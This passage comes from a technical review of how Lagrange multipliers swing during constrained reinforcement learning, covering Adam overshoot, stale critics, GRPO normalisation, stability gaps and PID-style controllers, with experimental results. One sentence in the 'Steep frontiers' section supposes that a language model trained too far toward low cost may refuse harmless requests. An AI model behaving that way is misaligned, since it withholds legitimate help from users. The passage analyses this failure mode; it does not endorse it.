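where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the decay rates of $m$ and $v$. For a tenfold jump with the usual rates, the formula gives these values:

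| Updates since the jump | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size relative to normal | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.25 |

Steps peak at 5.2 times their normal size on the 17th update. Over the first 100 updates, the parameter moves as far as it normally would in about 400. Doubling the gradient produces a peak of 1.9 times normal, and no jump, however large, produces a peak above about 6.6 times normal.

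Ellis and colleagues describe 16 updates per batch of experience as common in PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the robot experiments of Stooke and colleagues and of Spoor and colleagues. If $\lambda$ jumps at the start of a batch, the steps are largest near the end of it, before a new cost measurement can show the effect.

The same formula applies when pressure falls. If the gradient shrinks to a tenth of its former size, the steps do too, and after 1,000 updates they are still only 16% of normal. Adam's steps would therefore be too large as $\lambda$ rises and too small as it falls, which would slow the recovery. These effects should be weaker in practice because real gradients are noisy, $\lambda$ usually climbs over many updates, and rescaling the objective removes much of the growth in the gradient.

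Gradient clipping also weakens them. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a set limit before Adam processes it, so $k$ can't exceed the ratio of that limit to the normal gradient length. If normal gradients are half as long as the limit, Adam receives a tenfold jump as a doubling. If they already reach the limit, Adam receives gradients of the same length as before. But clipping shortens the reward and cost terms together, so it doesn't change the reward's share of the gradient.

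Ellis and colleagues tested a remedy that restarts Adam's step counter whenever the objective changes but keeps both averages. Their experiment had no multiplier, but it used DQN, an algorithm whose learning targets change abruptly at intervals. On ten Atari games, the human-normalised score rose from 28.8% to 65.7%. Clearing the averages as well gave only 23.5%, so the old averages contained useful information. Restarting the counter also shrinks the steps when no jump has occurred, which may account for part of the gain.

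Another test is to set Adam's two decay rates equal. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* that $v$ is then never smaller than $m^2$, so a step never exceeds its normal size. When Ellis and colleagues tried equal rates with PPO in Craftax, a survival game, they found no significant difference from ordinary Adam, so oversized steps were apparently not the main obstacle there.

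### Stale critics

A critic predicts the total reward a policy will collect from a given situation onwards, and the training algorithm uses this prediction to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected. The simplest design trains a single critic on the combined reward $r - \lambda c$. When $\lambda$ changes, the correct predictions change at once, but the critic has to relearn them from new experience.

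The error falls mainly on delayed costs. A one-step estimate of an action's advantage is

$$r - \lambda_{\text{new}}\, c + \gamma V_{\text{old}}(s') - V_{\text{old}}(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula charges immediate costs at the new multiplier and all later ones at the old. Suppose that $\lambda$ has risen from 1 to 4. The robot in the room of fragile objects can brush against a vase now or take a turn that leads to the same contact several steps later. Ignoring discounting, the immediate contact counts as 4 and the later one as 1, so the robot learns to postpone contacts instead of avoiding them.

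When $\lambda$ falls back to 1, a single critic still counts the later contact as 4. It therefore undervalues routes with a distant risk, and the policy stays overcautious. Using separate critics for reward and cost solves this part of the problem, because training can combine their predictions as $V_R - \lambda V_C$ with the current $\lambda$. Stooke and colleagues use two critics for this reason, though their main experiments don't compare them with a single critic. Both critics still lag when the policy changes.

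A related difficulty arises when a constraint applies only at the end of a long task. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle over 3,605 steps, with a limit on the battery's charge at the last step only. PPO with a multiplier and a critic sustained an average feasibility rate of 27.4%, against 75.4% for a method without a critic. They attribute the difference to critic errors that compound over long horizons. The method without a critic also ranked trajectories by how well they met the limit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the critic or of its response to changes in $\lambda$.

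### Normalising the combined reward

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training language models, samples a group of responses to one prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that this division interferes with multipliers.

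The obvious way to add constraints is to combine reward and costs first and normalise the sum:

$$S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k, \qquad A = \frac{S - \text{mean}(S)}{\sigma_S}.$$

If each cost is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the effective weight of constraint $k$ is $\lambda_k \sigma_k / \sigma_S$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that cost within the group before scaling. Since $\sigma_S$ depends on every multiplier, changing one multiplier changes the weight of every other term.

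For example, suppose the reward and two costs are independent, have equal variance, and each have a multiplier of 1. Their effective weights are all 0.58. Raising the first cost's multiplier to 4.5 increases its effective weight to only 0.95 and cuts the weights of the reward and the second cost to 0.21. The second constraint loses almost two-thirds of its influence even though its multiplier has not changed.

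The reward and the second cost keep the same ratio within this group because they share a denominator. But the denominator varies by prompt, so some prompts contribute more to the update than others. The effective weights also depend on how often the policy breaks each constraint. A violation that occurs in half of the responses has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that occurs in 1% has a standard deviation of 0.1.

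Girgis and colleagues' Constrained GRPO normalises the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers, which removes the effect of the common denominator. The multipliers and the reward's weight add up to 1, so raising one still takes weight from the others, as in Stooke and colleagues' rescaling. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the new update does not exactly follow the original Lagrangian.

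In a first experiment, an agent crossed a 10 × 10 grid to a goal while avoiding lava and low battery, each with a limit of 1%. When the researchers normalised the sum, violations of both constraints fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger and noisier than the multipliers, and at about 150,000 steps the order of importance of the goal and the lava reversed. With separate normalisation, the agent used the small amount of violation the limits allowed, and results varied less between runs.

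Two larger experiments measured performance at the end of training. One trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes, with a target of 99% compliance with constraints on collisions, staying in the drivable area and direction of travel. The other trained models of three sizes to answer school mathematics problems briefly, with constraints on the correctness and form of the answer.

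| Test | Sum normalised | Each term normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score, real scenes | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Driving score, synthetic scenes | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| Correct answers, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Correct answers, 3 billion parameters | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Correct answers, 7 billion parameters | 73.1% | 88.7% |

In synthetic scenes, normalising the sum left the driving model slightly below 0.444, its score before reinforcement learning. But unlike in the grid, the constraints were too weak. The drivable-area constraint missed its target even with its multiplier near the maximum, while progress along the route kept increasing. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model shows a similar imbalance. Its answers averaged 120 tokens with the sum normalised and 257 with separate normalisation, so normalising the sum apparently favoured brevity over correctness.

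Measurements thus show that the order of normalisation can cause poor final performance, by making the pressure too strong or too weak. It may also cause temporary losses, but this is an inference. If a constraint did not respond to its multiplier, $\lambda$ would accumulate, as in windup, and the pressure could rise suddenly once the effective weight recovered.

PPO with a multiplier and a critic scored slightly higher than Constrained GRPO both in synthetic driving scenes (0.536) and with the largest mathematics model (89.1%), so using a critic does not always reduce performance.

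### Steep frontiers

Even with perfect updates, the same excess pressure reduces return more in some tasks than in others. The return-cost frontier plots the best return available at each level of cost. For a given $\lambda$, the best policy lies where the slope of this curve equals $\lambda$, so the slope at the limit is $\lambda^*$. Near the limit, each unit of cost reduction beyond what the limit requires lowers return by about $\lambda^*$ units.

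In the worked example, the best response to a fixed multiplier is $x = 3 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $\lambda^*$ by $\delta$, the loss rises by $\lambda^*\delta + \tfrac12\delta^2$. When the limit is $x \le 1$, $\lambda^*$ is 2 and an excess of 1 adds 2.5 to the loss. When the limit is loosened to $x \le 2.5$, $\lambda^*$ is 0.5 and the same excess adds 1.

A straight section of the frontier is even more dangerous because all its points have the same slope. If the multiplier rises from slightly below that slope to slightly above it, the best policy jumps from the high-cost end of the section to the low-cost end. A language model that has moved too far toward the low-cost end of its frontier may refuse harmless requests.

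Spoor and colleagues measured frontiers whose slopes differ between tasks and between limits in the same task. These slopes describe policies after long training at a fixed $\lambda$. A policy in the middle of a swing in $\lambda$ usually lies below the frontier, so its return may be lower than the frontier's.

### The stability gap

The best measurements of temporary losses after a change of objective come from continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks on earlier tasks after every update, whereas previous studies had usually tested them only at the end of each task. They found that accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply at the start of each new task and then partly recovered, which they called the stability gap.

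The networks also rehearsed stored examples of earlier tasks. In an image-recognition experiment with 20 tasks, final accuracy averaged 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy measured on earlier tasks averaged 0.5%. Testing only once every 1,000 updates raised the measured minimum to 3.6% because it missed the lowest points.

Larger changes produced deeper drops. In another experiment, each new task rotated images of handwritten digits by a fixed angle. Increasing the angle from 10° to 80° lowered final accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, but lowered minimum accuracy from 94.3% to 69.2%.

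De Lange and colleagues attribute the drop to an imbalance of gradients. A network that has finished learning a task has almost no gradient left on it, so the new task determines the first updates almost alone. Once accuracy on the old task has fallen, the gradient on that task grows again and the network relearns it. A KL penalty that keeps the network close to its former outputs does not prevent the first step, because the penalty has no gradient while the network is identical to its former version.

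The same reasoning applies to a policy that has finished training without a constraint. Its reward gradient is close to zero, so the cost gradient sets the direction of the first updates even when $\lambda$ is small. This extension to multipliers is an inference.

The absence of earlier tasks' data from training cannot fully explain the loss. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), models trained on all the data from every task so far, and their accuracy on the first task still dropped severely when training switched to a new task. *Chunking* (2023) reports similar drops when training data merely arrives in successive chunks, and attributes them to large gradients and large steps.

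The choice of optimiser sometimes has a large effect on the temporary drop. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, also trained on all tasks at once. On handwritten digits, the average drop on earlier tasks was 28% with Adam and 27% with momentum, but only 3% with plain gradient descent. All three finished at about 99% accuracy, so testing only at the end would have missed the difference. Clearing the optimiser's stored averages at each task switch often reduced the drop. But on one harder image benchmark, all three had drops of 23% to 26%. The curvature of the old task's loss also rose after a switch. This fits the account of unstable steps, although no multiplier caused the rise.

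Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) extended the finding to reinforcement learning in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They trained four algorithms to balance a pole on a cart, in three versions that differed only in how the observations were encoded. After each switch to a new version, they kept training on the earlier ones too. Across 50 runs per algorithm, all four lost much of their return on an earlier version after at least one switch, then recovered partly or fully.

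The drop occurred whether the researchers cleared the optimiser's state or kept it, so optimiser lag cannot be its only cause. They also tested policies on the straight line between the parameters before and after each switch. For two of the algorithms, return along this line stayed close to its level at both ends, although it fell steeply during training. Good intermediate policies therefore existed, but training passed through worse ones.

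These experiments change the objective abruptly and have no cost limit. A multiplier usually changes the objective in smaller steps, which should cause smaller drops, based on De Lange and colleagues' rotation results. Still, the experiments show that a temporary loss can occur even when the final objective is suitable.

### What makes a loss reversible

A network can stop showing a behaviour but still have the ability behind it. If training has only made useful actions less likely, lowering $\lambda$ can make them more likely again. If large steps have damaged the features the network uses to recognise situations, it has to relearn those features.

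Recovery also depends on the available data. The networks in the stability-gap experiments could always train on earlier tasks, but PPO learns only from what the current policy does. If a robot crosses the room in one episode in 1,000 and each batch has 50 episodes, it completes one crossing every 20 batches on average.

For a policy that chooses between crossing and waiting, the gradient on its preference for crossing is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of crossing, so it shrinks as $p$ approaches 0. Even with exact gradients, returning to $p = 0.5$ takes about 76 times as long from 0.001 as from 0.1. A short overshoot that leaves some exploration is therefore much easier to reverse than one that makes the policy almost certain to wait. Small Adam steps and a stale critic would prolong the recovery.

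Recovery is often incomplete. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) describes methods that regain only part of the lost performance. Losses can also accumulate over repeated switches. In *STABLE*, Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on 100 tasks in succession without stored examples. With ordinary Adam, the classifier's final accuracy was 0.66%.

Adding a multiplier that rose when the parameters moved too far from the previous solution increased this figure to 73.12%. This protected capability because it limited the drift that caused the forgetting. With a multiplier on cost, however, each new cycle moves the parameters again, so capability has to recover as quickly as it is lost.

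## Controllers that damp the multiplier

Every swing of $\lambda$ can reduce capability that later training only partly restores, so several methods try to prevent the swings. They change how $\lambda$ responds to the measured cost and leave the policy's learning algorithm unchanged. Most borrow from control engineering, where the usual remedy for a slow integral controller is to make it respond to the present error and its trend as well as to the accumulated error.

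### The PID update

Stooke and colleagues brought this remedy to constrained reinforcement learning. After batch $k$ of experience, their rule takes the measured cost $J_{C,k}$ and makes four calculations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
v_k &= J_{C,k} - d \\
u_k &= \max(0,\; J_{C,k} - J_{C,k-1}) \\
s_k &= \max(0,\; s_{k-1} + v_k) \\
\lambda_k &= \max(0,\; K_P v_k + K_I s_k + K_D u_k)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line computes the violation, which is negative when the policy is under its limit. The second computes how much the cost has risen since the last update, counting a fall as zero. The third adds the violation to a stored total. The fourth weights these quantities by their gains to give the new multiplier. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the rule reduces to the ordinary one.

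The proportional term, $K_P v_k$, makes the pressure depend on the policy's current behavior. Suppose the robot in the room of fragile objects has a limit of 25 contacts, with $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_P = 0.1$. At 75 contacts, the proportional term immediately adds 5 to $\lambda$. This contribution shrinks to zero as contacts fall to 25, and at 15 contacts the term subtracts 1. The integral term would need ten updates at 15 contacts to lower $\lambda$ by the same amount. The integral term is still necessary because the proportional term is zero at the limit and so cannot supply the steady pressure that keeps a policy there.

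Unlike the other two terms, the derivative term, $K_D u_k$, responds to a rising cost even before the policy reaches the limit.

Each maximum in the rule is a projection at zero. Projecting the stored total prevents windup while the policy complies. Projecting the change in cost keeps a rapid fall in cost from reducing the penalty while the policy is still over its limit. Projecting $\lambda$ prevents a negative multiplier, which would reward the policy for incurring cost. It also lets the penalty drop to zero quickly, even when the stored total is not empty. If the stored total contributes 0.5 and the robot makes 15 contacts, the sum is −0.5, so $\lambda$ drops to zero. The stored 0.5 takes effect again as soon as contacts return to 25.

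### How the proportional term damps the swings

Differentiating the proportional term with respect to time adds $K_P\,dg/dt$ to the multiplier's rate of change, where $g$ is the violation. Stooke and colleagues substitute this into Platt and Barr's equation and get

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + \bigl(A + K_P\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\bigr)\frac{dx}{dt} + K_I\, g\,\nabla g = 0 .$$

The spring force is unchanged, but the drag increases. The new matrix removes energy at the rate $K_P\,(dg/dt)^2$, so it can never add energy to the system. It resists only movement that changes the violation, so the parameters can still move freely in directions that don't change the cost. It also works when $A$ is zero, where the ordinary rule oscillates forever.

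Platt and Barr's remedy, a penalty on the squared violation, produces the same damping, but it adds a term that depends on the constraint's curvature and can reduce the damping in some directions. The penalty also changes the policy's objective, whereas the proportional term changes only $\lambda$.

In the worked example of minimising $\tfrac12(x-3)^2$ subject to $x \le 1$, the equation becomes

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + (1+K_P)\frac{dx}{dt} + K_I(x-1) = 0 .$$

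The system stops oscillating when $(1+K_P)^2 \ge 4K_I$. For the fast multiplier with $K_I = 4$, critical damping requires $K_P = 3$. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and the controller terms set only its rate of change, then $x = 1 + (2+4t)e^{-2t}$, which approaches the limit from above without crossing it.

But the PID update sets $\lambda$ directly from the error. At the start $x$ is 2 over its limit, so $\lambda$ jumps to 3 × 2 = 6, three times its correct value. The solution is $x = 1 + (2-2t)e^{-2t}$, so $x$ reaches its limit at $t = 1$ and falls to a minimum of 0.95, an overshoot of about 0.05.

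| Rule, all with $K_I = 4$ | Initial $\lambda$ | Limit first met at | Lowest $x$ | Highest loss | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral only | 0 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 4.17 | 1.6 |
| $K_P = 3$, setting the rate of $\lambda$ | 0 | never | 1.00 (approached) | 2.00 (approached) | 2.0 |
| $K_P = 3$, setting $\lambda$ directly | 6 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2.10 | 0.57 |
| The same, error averaged over 1 unit of time | 0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 3.86 | 1.2 |

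The third row is the best compromise. Total violation, which counts only the time above the limit, is about a third of that of integral control alone, and the temporary loss beyond what the constraint requires falls from 2.17 to 0.10. The jump in $\lambda$ helps here because the pressure is greatest at the start and falls as $x$ approaches the limit. In a neural network, the same jump could cause the oversized steps and stale critics that come with any sudden change in $\lambda$.

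The last row shows the effect of averaging the error before it reaches the proportional term. Designers usually use a running average because measured costs are noisy and a proportional term passes the noise straight on to $\lambda$. Averaging also removes the jump. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, starts the average at zero and can give each new error a weight of only 5%. With that weight, a constant error takes about 20 updates to reach 64% of its full effect. In the worked example, averaging over one unit of time delays the proportional term so much that nearly all of the overshoot returns. Averaging over a tenth of a unit leaves an overshoot of only about 0.07.

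### Results on simulated robots

Stooke and colleagues tested their rule on four Safety Gym tasks. A point robot and a four-legged robot had to reach goals under cost limits of 25 and 50, while a wheeled robot and the four-legged one had to press buttons under limits of 50 and 200. The researchers compared $K_P$ values of 0, 0.25 and 1, varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude, and averaged four runs for each setting.

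Proportional control lowered the sum of violations, the researchers' main score, on all four tasks for any $K_I$ below about 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated and $K_P$ made little difference. On the harder goal task, proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise once $K_I$ exceeded 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high over a wide range. Some settings combined high return with low total violation, which integral control alone did not achieve at any $K_I$.

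The most informative comparison for capability used three controllers on the four-legged robot's button task. Two were the integral-only controllers described earlier. Cost oscillated under the moderate one ($K_I = 0.001$), while the fast one ($K_I = 0.1$) steadied the cost but had a wildly swinging multiplier and lower returns. The third kept $K_I$ at 0.001 and added proportional control, which damped most of the cost swings and held the multiplier fairly steady. Of the two controllers that steadied the cost, only this one kept returns high. According to the researchers, a steady multiplier lets the robot learn about its task at every iteration.

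In separate tests, derivative control prevented the cost from overshooting its limit, with or without a proportional term. When the researchers raised the limit midway through training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the wheeled one, derivative control made the cost climb more gradually and overshoot the new limit less.

A gradual climb in cost is useful to someone monitoring a robot for danger, but it may prolong a temporary collapse. An overcautious policy usually has to let its cost rise in order to recover, and the derivative term penalises that rise. In the worked example, adding $K_D = 1$ to the integral-only controller increases the time taken to climb from the lowest point back to the limit from 0.94 to 1.26. It also raises the next peak of $x$ from 1.39 to 1.51, because a derivative term acts as extra inertia when $x$ responds to $\lambda$ immediately. Stooke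 and colleagues' equations contain the same effect, and they warn that derivative control may be prone to instability. Derivative control still helped their robots, plausibly because a real policy responds late, which makes early warning more useful.

### Why momentum makes the swings worse

Sohrabi and colleagues developed a close relative called νPI, which has no derivative term and averages the error in the proportional one. With $e_t$ as the violation at step $t$, the rule is

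$$\xi_t = \nu\,\xi_{t-1} + (1-\nu)\,e_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_0 + K_P\,\xi_t + K_I\sum_{\tau=0}^{t} e_\tau ,$$

followed by the usual projection at zero for an inequality constraint. Setting $\nu = 0$ switches off the averaging and gives plain PI control, and if the two gains are also equal, the rule is an "optimistic" gradient update of the kind used in game theory.

Without averaging, each step changes $\lambda$ by $K_I e_t + K_P(e_t - e_{t-1})$. This change can be negative while the policy is still over its limit, if the violation has shrunk enough. With equal gains, $\lambda$ falls when the violation is less than half its previous size. The ordinary rule would keep raising $\lambda$ until the violation reached zero.

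The same formula explains why momentum makes the swings worse. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that applying momentum to the multiplier, with step size $\alpha$ and momentum coefficient $\beta$, is the same as running νPI with $\nu = \beta$ and

$$K_I = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}, \qquad K_P = -\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\beta)^2} .$$

A typical momentum coefficient of 0.9 gives $K_I = 10\alpha$ and $K_P = -90\alpha$. The proportional gain is negative, so momentum reduces damping while it speeds up the integral. Nesterov momentum never gives a positive proportional gain either.

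Negative momentum gives a positive $K_P$, and researchers have used it to stabilize other two-player training problems. But for $\beta$ between −1 and 0, $K_P$ is always less than half of $K_I$, and many problems need far more. On the small classification problem with 70 constraints, νPI was the only method that found the correct multipliers, and it did so only when $K_P$ was at least about 1. With a larger $K_P$, a wider range of $K_I$ values worked.

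### The sparsity experiment

In their main test of lost capacity, Sohrabi and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it for 200 passes through the data while limiting its density, the share of weights in the constrained layers that could stay active. An overshoot here means that training switched off more weights than the limit required.

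With a single 30% density limit for the whole network, density under the ordinary rule overshot and only partly recovered, ending 13.9 percentage points below the limit. With Adam, the multiplier fell faster once the network met the limit, and the network regained more capacity. With νPI, density ended within 0.2 points of the limit. The published curves track density and the multiplier during training, so they show a temporary loss of capacity but not whether accuracy also fell and recovered.

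Raising the proportional gain, $K_P$, brought the network closer to its limit. With a limit of 50%, the ordinary rule ended 17.0 points below the limit. A $K_P$ of 0.8 reduced the gap to 13.8 points and a $K_P$ of 4 reduced it to 3.3, while a $K_P$ of 9.6 left the network 0.2 points over. Accuracy on test images hardly changed, from 87.9% to 88.1%, so this network could lose a third of its permitted weights with little effect on accuracy.

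Overshoot did more harm when every layer had its own limit. The table gives average accuracy on test images over five runs.

| Density limit per layer | Ordinary rule | Dual restarts | νPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 86.2% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| 10% | 49.6% | 73.1% | 42.8% |

The 84.1% and 85.3% given earlier for this test are results for a limit of 70%, not 30%. The paper's main text gives the limit as 30%, but its appendix lists the same results under 70%, and the relative violations are consistent only with 70%.

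Under the 70% limit, the gap between the ordinary rule and νPI is 2.1 points, hardly more than the spread between runs of the ordinary rule. The 30% limit gives much stronger evidence. The ordinary rule left the layers 17 to 25 points below that limit, so some kept only about a sixth of the weights the limit allowed, and the network was nine to ten points less accurate than with the other two methods.

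νPI failed under the 10% limit. Its average test accuracy was below that of the ordinary rule and varied widely between runs, even though its accuracy on the training images was ten points higher. Its layers ended between 1.9 points under the limit and 0.9 points over, so a large overshoot cannot explain the result. Good control of the constraint did not guarantee a good network.

### Dual restarts

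The middle column of the table comes from dual restarts, which reset a multiplier to zero once its constraint has room to spare. Zero is the multiplier's game-theoretic best response at that moment, because a limit that the policy already meets needs no enforcement.

A reset discards the surplus accumulated in $\lambda$, but also the part that the policy still needs. In the worked example with $K_I = 4$, resetting $\lambda$ when $x$ drops below 1 releases $x$ completely. It then climbs to 1.71 before the growing multiplier pulls it back, and another reset restarts the cycle. The loss never exceeds 2, so there is no temporary collapse, but $x$ averages about 0.45 over its limit indefinitely. The sparse networks did much better because their multipliers moved slowly, and they finished at most about 2 points over their limits.

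Restarts are unsuitable for problems that need a lasting multiplier or have noisy measurements. In Sohrabi and colleagues' sparsity test, νPI was the only method to end with a positive $\lambda$. New networks trained with a constant penalty at that value had a density very close to the target. The ordinary rule ended with a multiplier of zero, and a network trained with that penalty kept all its weights.

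### Disturbance observers and gradual limits

In January 2026, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* proposed a more elaborate controller based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything the designer cannot model as a single disturbance and tries to cancel it. In training, the disturbance includes noisy measurements and the upward pressure on cost as the policy learns to earn more reward.

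The method assumes a simple model of how cost responds to the multiplier:

$$\frac{d^2J_C}{dt^2} = f(t) - \lambda(t) .$$

Here $f$ is the disturbance. An observer (a small running calculation, not a neural network) compares the change in cost with the change $\lambda$ alone should have caused, and attributes the difference to $f$. If cost falls more slowly than expected, the disturbance must be pushing it up, so the controller raises $\lambda$ by the estimated amount without waiting for violations to accumulate. The observer gain $\omega_o$ sets how fast the estimate approaches $f$. If $f$ changes at a rate of at most $L_f$, the lasting error of the estimate is at most $L_f/\omega_o$.

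The second part of the method is a limit that tightens gradually. An untrained policy may be far over its limit, and demanding compliance at once would send $\lambda$ up sharply. The controller therefore follows a moving target $r(t)$ that begins at the current cost. If the cost is initially steady, the target is

$$r(t) = d + \bigl(J_C(0) - d\bigr)(1 + c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t} ,$$

where $c_r$ is the speed of tightening. For a robot with 75 contacts and a limit of 25, $c_r = 0.1$ gives targets of about 62 at $t = 10$, 45 at $t = 20$ and 27 at $t = 50$. This is a critically damped curve. With $c_r = 2$, it is exactly the path that $x$ followed in the worked example when $K_P = 3$ set the rate of $\lambda$.

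Written out in full, the controller turns out to be a PID rule that measures error from the moving target, with one extra term for the target's acceleration. Its gains are

$$K_P = k_1 + \omega_o k_2, \qquad K_I = \omega_o k_1, \qquad K_D = k_2 + \omega_o ,$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are settings chosen by the designer. The main novelties are thus the moving target and a value of $\omega_o$ that the program adjusts during training from recent changes in cost.

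The experiments covered three robots and four tasks, with four learning algorithms and five runs of each combination, under a cost limit of 25. On the task of steering a racing car to a goal, PPO gave these averages over the whole of training:

| Multiplier rule | Episodes over the limit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.9% | 54.2 |
| PID | 72.3% | 49.0 |
| ADRC | 47.1% | 30.1 |

PID control did not always help. When the racing car had to push a box, PPO with PID broke the limit in 70.8% of episodes, compared with 57.9% under the ordinary rule and 47.3% under ADRC. The PID controller used one set of gains throughout, so its high rate may be due to poor tuning. ADRC's gains also differed from the PID baseline's, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the observer. At $\omega_o = 1$, for example, ADRC's derivative gain would be about a hundred times as large.

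Both the moving target and the automatic adjustment of $\omega_o$ seem to matter. In one set of runs on the racing-car goal task, the complete method had a violation rate of 33%. Removing one part raised the rate to 54%, and removing the other raised it to 65%, but two tables in the paper differ on which removal produced which rate.

Greater safety sometimes came with lower reward. On a task in which a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed constraint, replacing PID with ADRC in the TRPO algorithm cut violations from 39.3% of episodes to 0.9%. Average cost fell from 24.4 to 12.0, less than half the limit, and average reward fell from 1,448 to 1,081. Spoor and colleagues found that the return-cost frontier for this robot is steep below a cost of about 25, so such caution should lower return. On a swimming task, by contrast, ADRC raised reward from 27.7 to 35.7.

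The swimming robot became much more cautious when the researchers added noise. At a moderate noise level, only 5.9% of episodes broke the limit and the average cost was 8.0, but reward fell from 35.7 to 16.2. *Enhance the Safety* presents the low violation rate as evidence of robustness. In terms of capability, the result is closer to a failure, because the robot lost more than half of its reward while using a third of its cost budget.

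### A benchmark with no winner

The March 2026 revision of Spoor and colleagues' benchmark is much less favourable to PID control. It reports 2,480 training runs on eight tasks, and most of the runs used fixed multipliers. Each task had two cost limits, which gives 16 comparisons between the ordinary rule, a PID rule and the best fixed multiplier.

No method was best in all 16 comparisons. Among averages that met the limit, the ordinary rule had the best result in seven comparisons, the PID rule in six and a fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining one, all three exceeded the limit. The PID rule exceeded the limit in seven comparisons and the ordinary rule in four, by less than 3 units of cost each time.

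The largest failure relative to the limit was on the point robot's goal task, where the cost limit was 10. The PID rule ended with an average cost of 27.5 and a return of 22.3, while the ordinary rule ended with a cost of 9.1 and a return of 6.6. The PID policy got its extra return by exceeding the limit, so the higher return is not evidence that it was more capable.

The controller's gains probably explain this result. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, $K_P = K_I = 0.0001$ with $K_D = 0$, which they list as a limitation. At a violation of 17.5, the proportional term adds only 0.00175 to $\lambda$, so the controller had almost no damping. Its integral gain was 1/350 of the ordinary rule's step size of 0.035. Even a constant violation of 17.5 over all 1,750 updates in a run would have raised $\lambda$ by only about 3. The rule thus behaved like a very slow integral controller,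 which, based on the worked example, should violate its limit for a long time without overshooting.

Stooke and colleagues compared proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 on their four tasks. Even after adjusting for their division of costs by ten, these gains were at least 250 times larger than the one Spoor and colleagues used. Spoor and colleagues describe their setting as the most common one in practice. If so, their benchmark shows a good deal about how PID multipliers perform with their usual settings, but very little about whether damping works.

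### Choosing the gains

Damping eases the trade-off between long violation and deep overshoot. An integral-only multiplier must change slowly to avoid overshooting, whereas a proportional term lets $\lambda$ rise quickly and ease off before the policy overcorrects. The sparsity experiment shows that avoiding overshoot can preserve much of the final performance when limits are tight. On the robots, a steadier multiplier was associated with higher returns. None of these experiments measured how deep a temporary drop below $J^*$ was.

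The right gains depend on the units of reward and cost. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes $\lambda^*$ ten times as large, and every gain has to increase by the same factor to keep the same dynamics. Stooke and colleagues' correction for the lengths of the reward and cost gradients removes most of this dependence. But the gains still have to be chosen, and Spoor and colleagues applied the same correction in the runs that missed their limits.

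Raising the proportional gain helps only up to a point. In the worked example with $K_I = 4$, a proportional gain of 3 raises the longest delay at which the oscillations still die out from 0.26 to about 0.48, but a gain of 10 lowers it to 0.16. Noise also limits the usable gain. In Sohrabi and colleagues' fairness experiment, νPI without averaging made the multipliers unstable. With averaging at $\nu = 0.99$, it reduced violations faster than the ordinary rule and reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89%.

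Sohrabi and colleagues suggest fixing a large $K_P$ first and then trying values of $K_I$ around a step size that works for the ordinary rule. If the policy still overshoots, the designer can raise $K_P$ further. ADRC is meant to reduce some of this work by adjusting $\omega_o$ automatically, but the designer must still choose how fast the constraint tightens. For PPO on the racing-car task, changing $c_r$ from 0.1 to 0.25 raised the violation rate from 33% to 63%.

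The score used for tuning matters as much as the search procedure, since tuning only for few violations would favour the noisy swimmer that used a third of its budget. To avoid temporary collapses, a designer has to plot return and the multiplier alongside cost throughout training, and penalise time spent well below the limit as well as time above it.

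## Guarantees for the average policy and for the last one

Primal-dual training can oscillate indefinitely even when it has a proof of convergence. Most such proofs cover a random mixture of all the policies a run visits, but designers deploy the last one. Some newer methods also have guarantees for the last policy, but the proofs apply only to policies much simpler than large neural networks.

### Why the mixture complies

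Suppose the robot in the room of fragile objects alternates during training between two policies, under a limit of 25 contacts per episode. One stands still and makes 0 contacts, and the other rushes and makes 50. A mixture policy that picks one of them at random before each episode averages 25 contacts, so it complies. But training ends on just one of the two, either the rushing policy, which exceeds the limit by 25, or the motionless one, which earns hardly any return.

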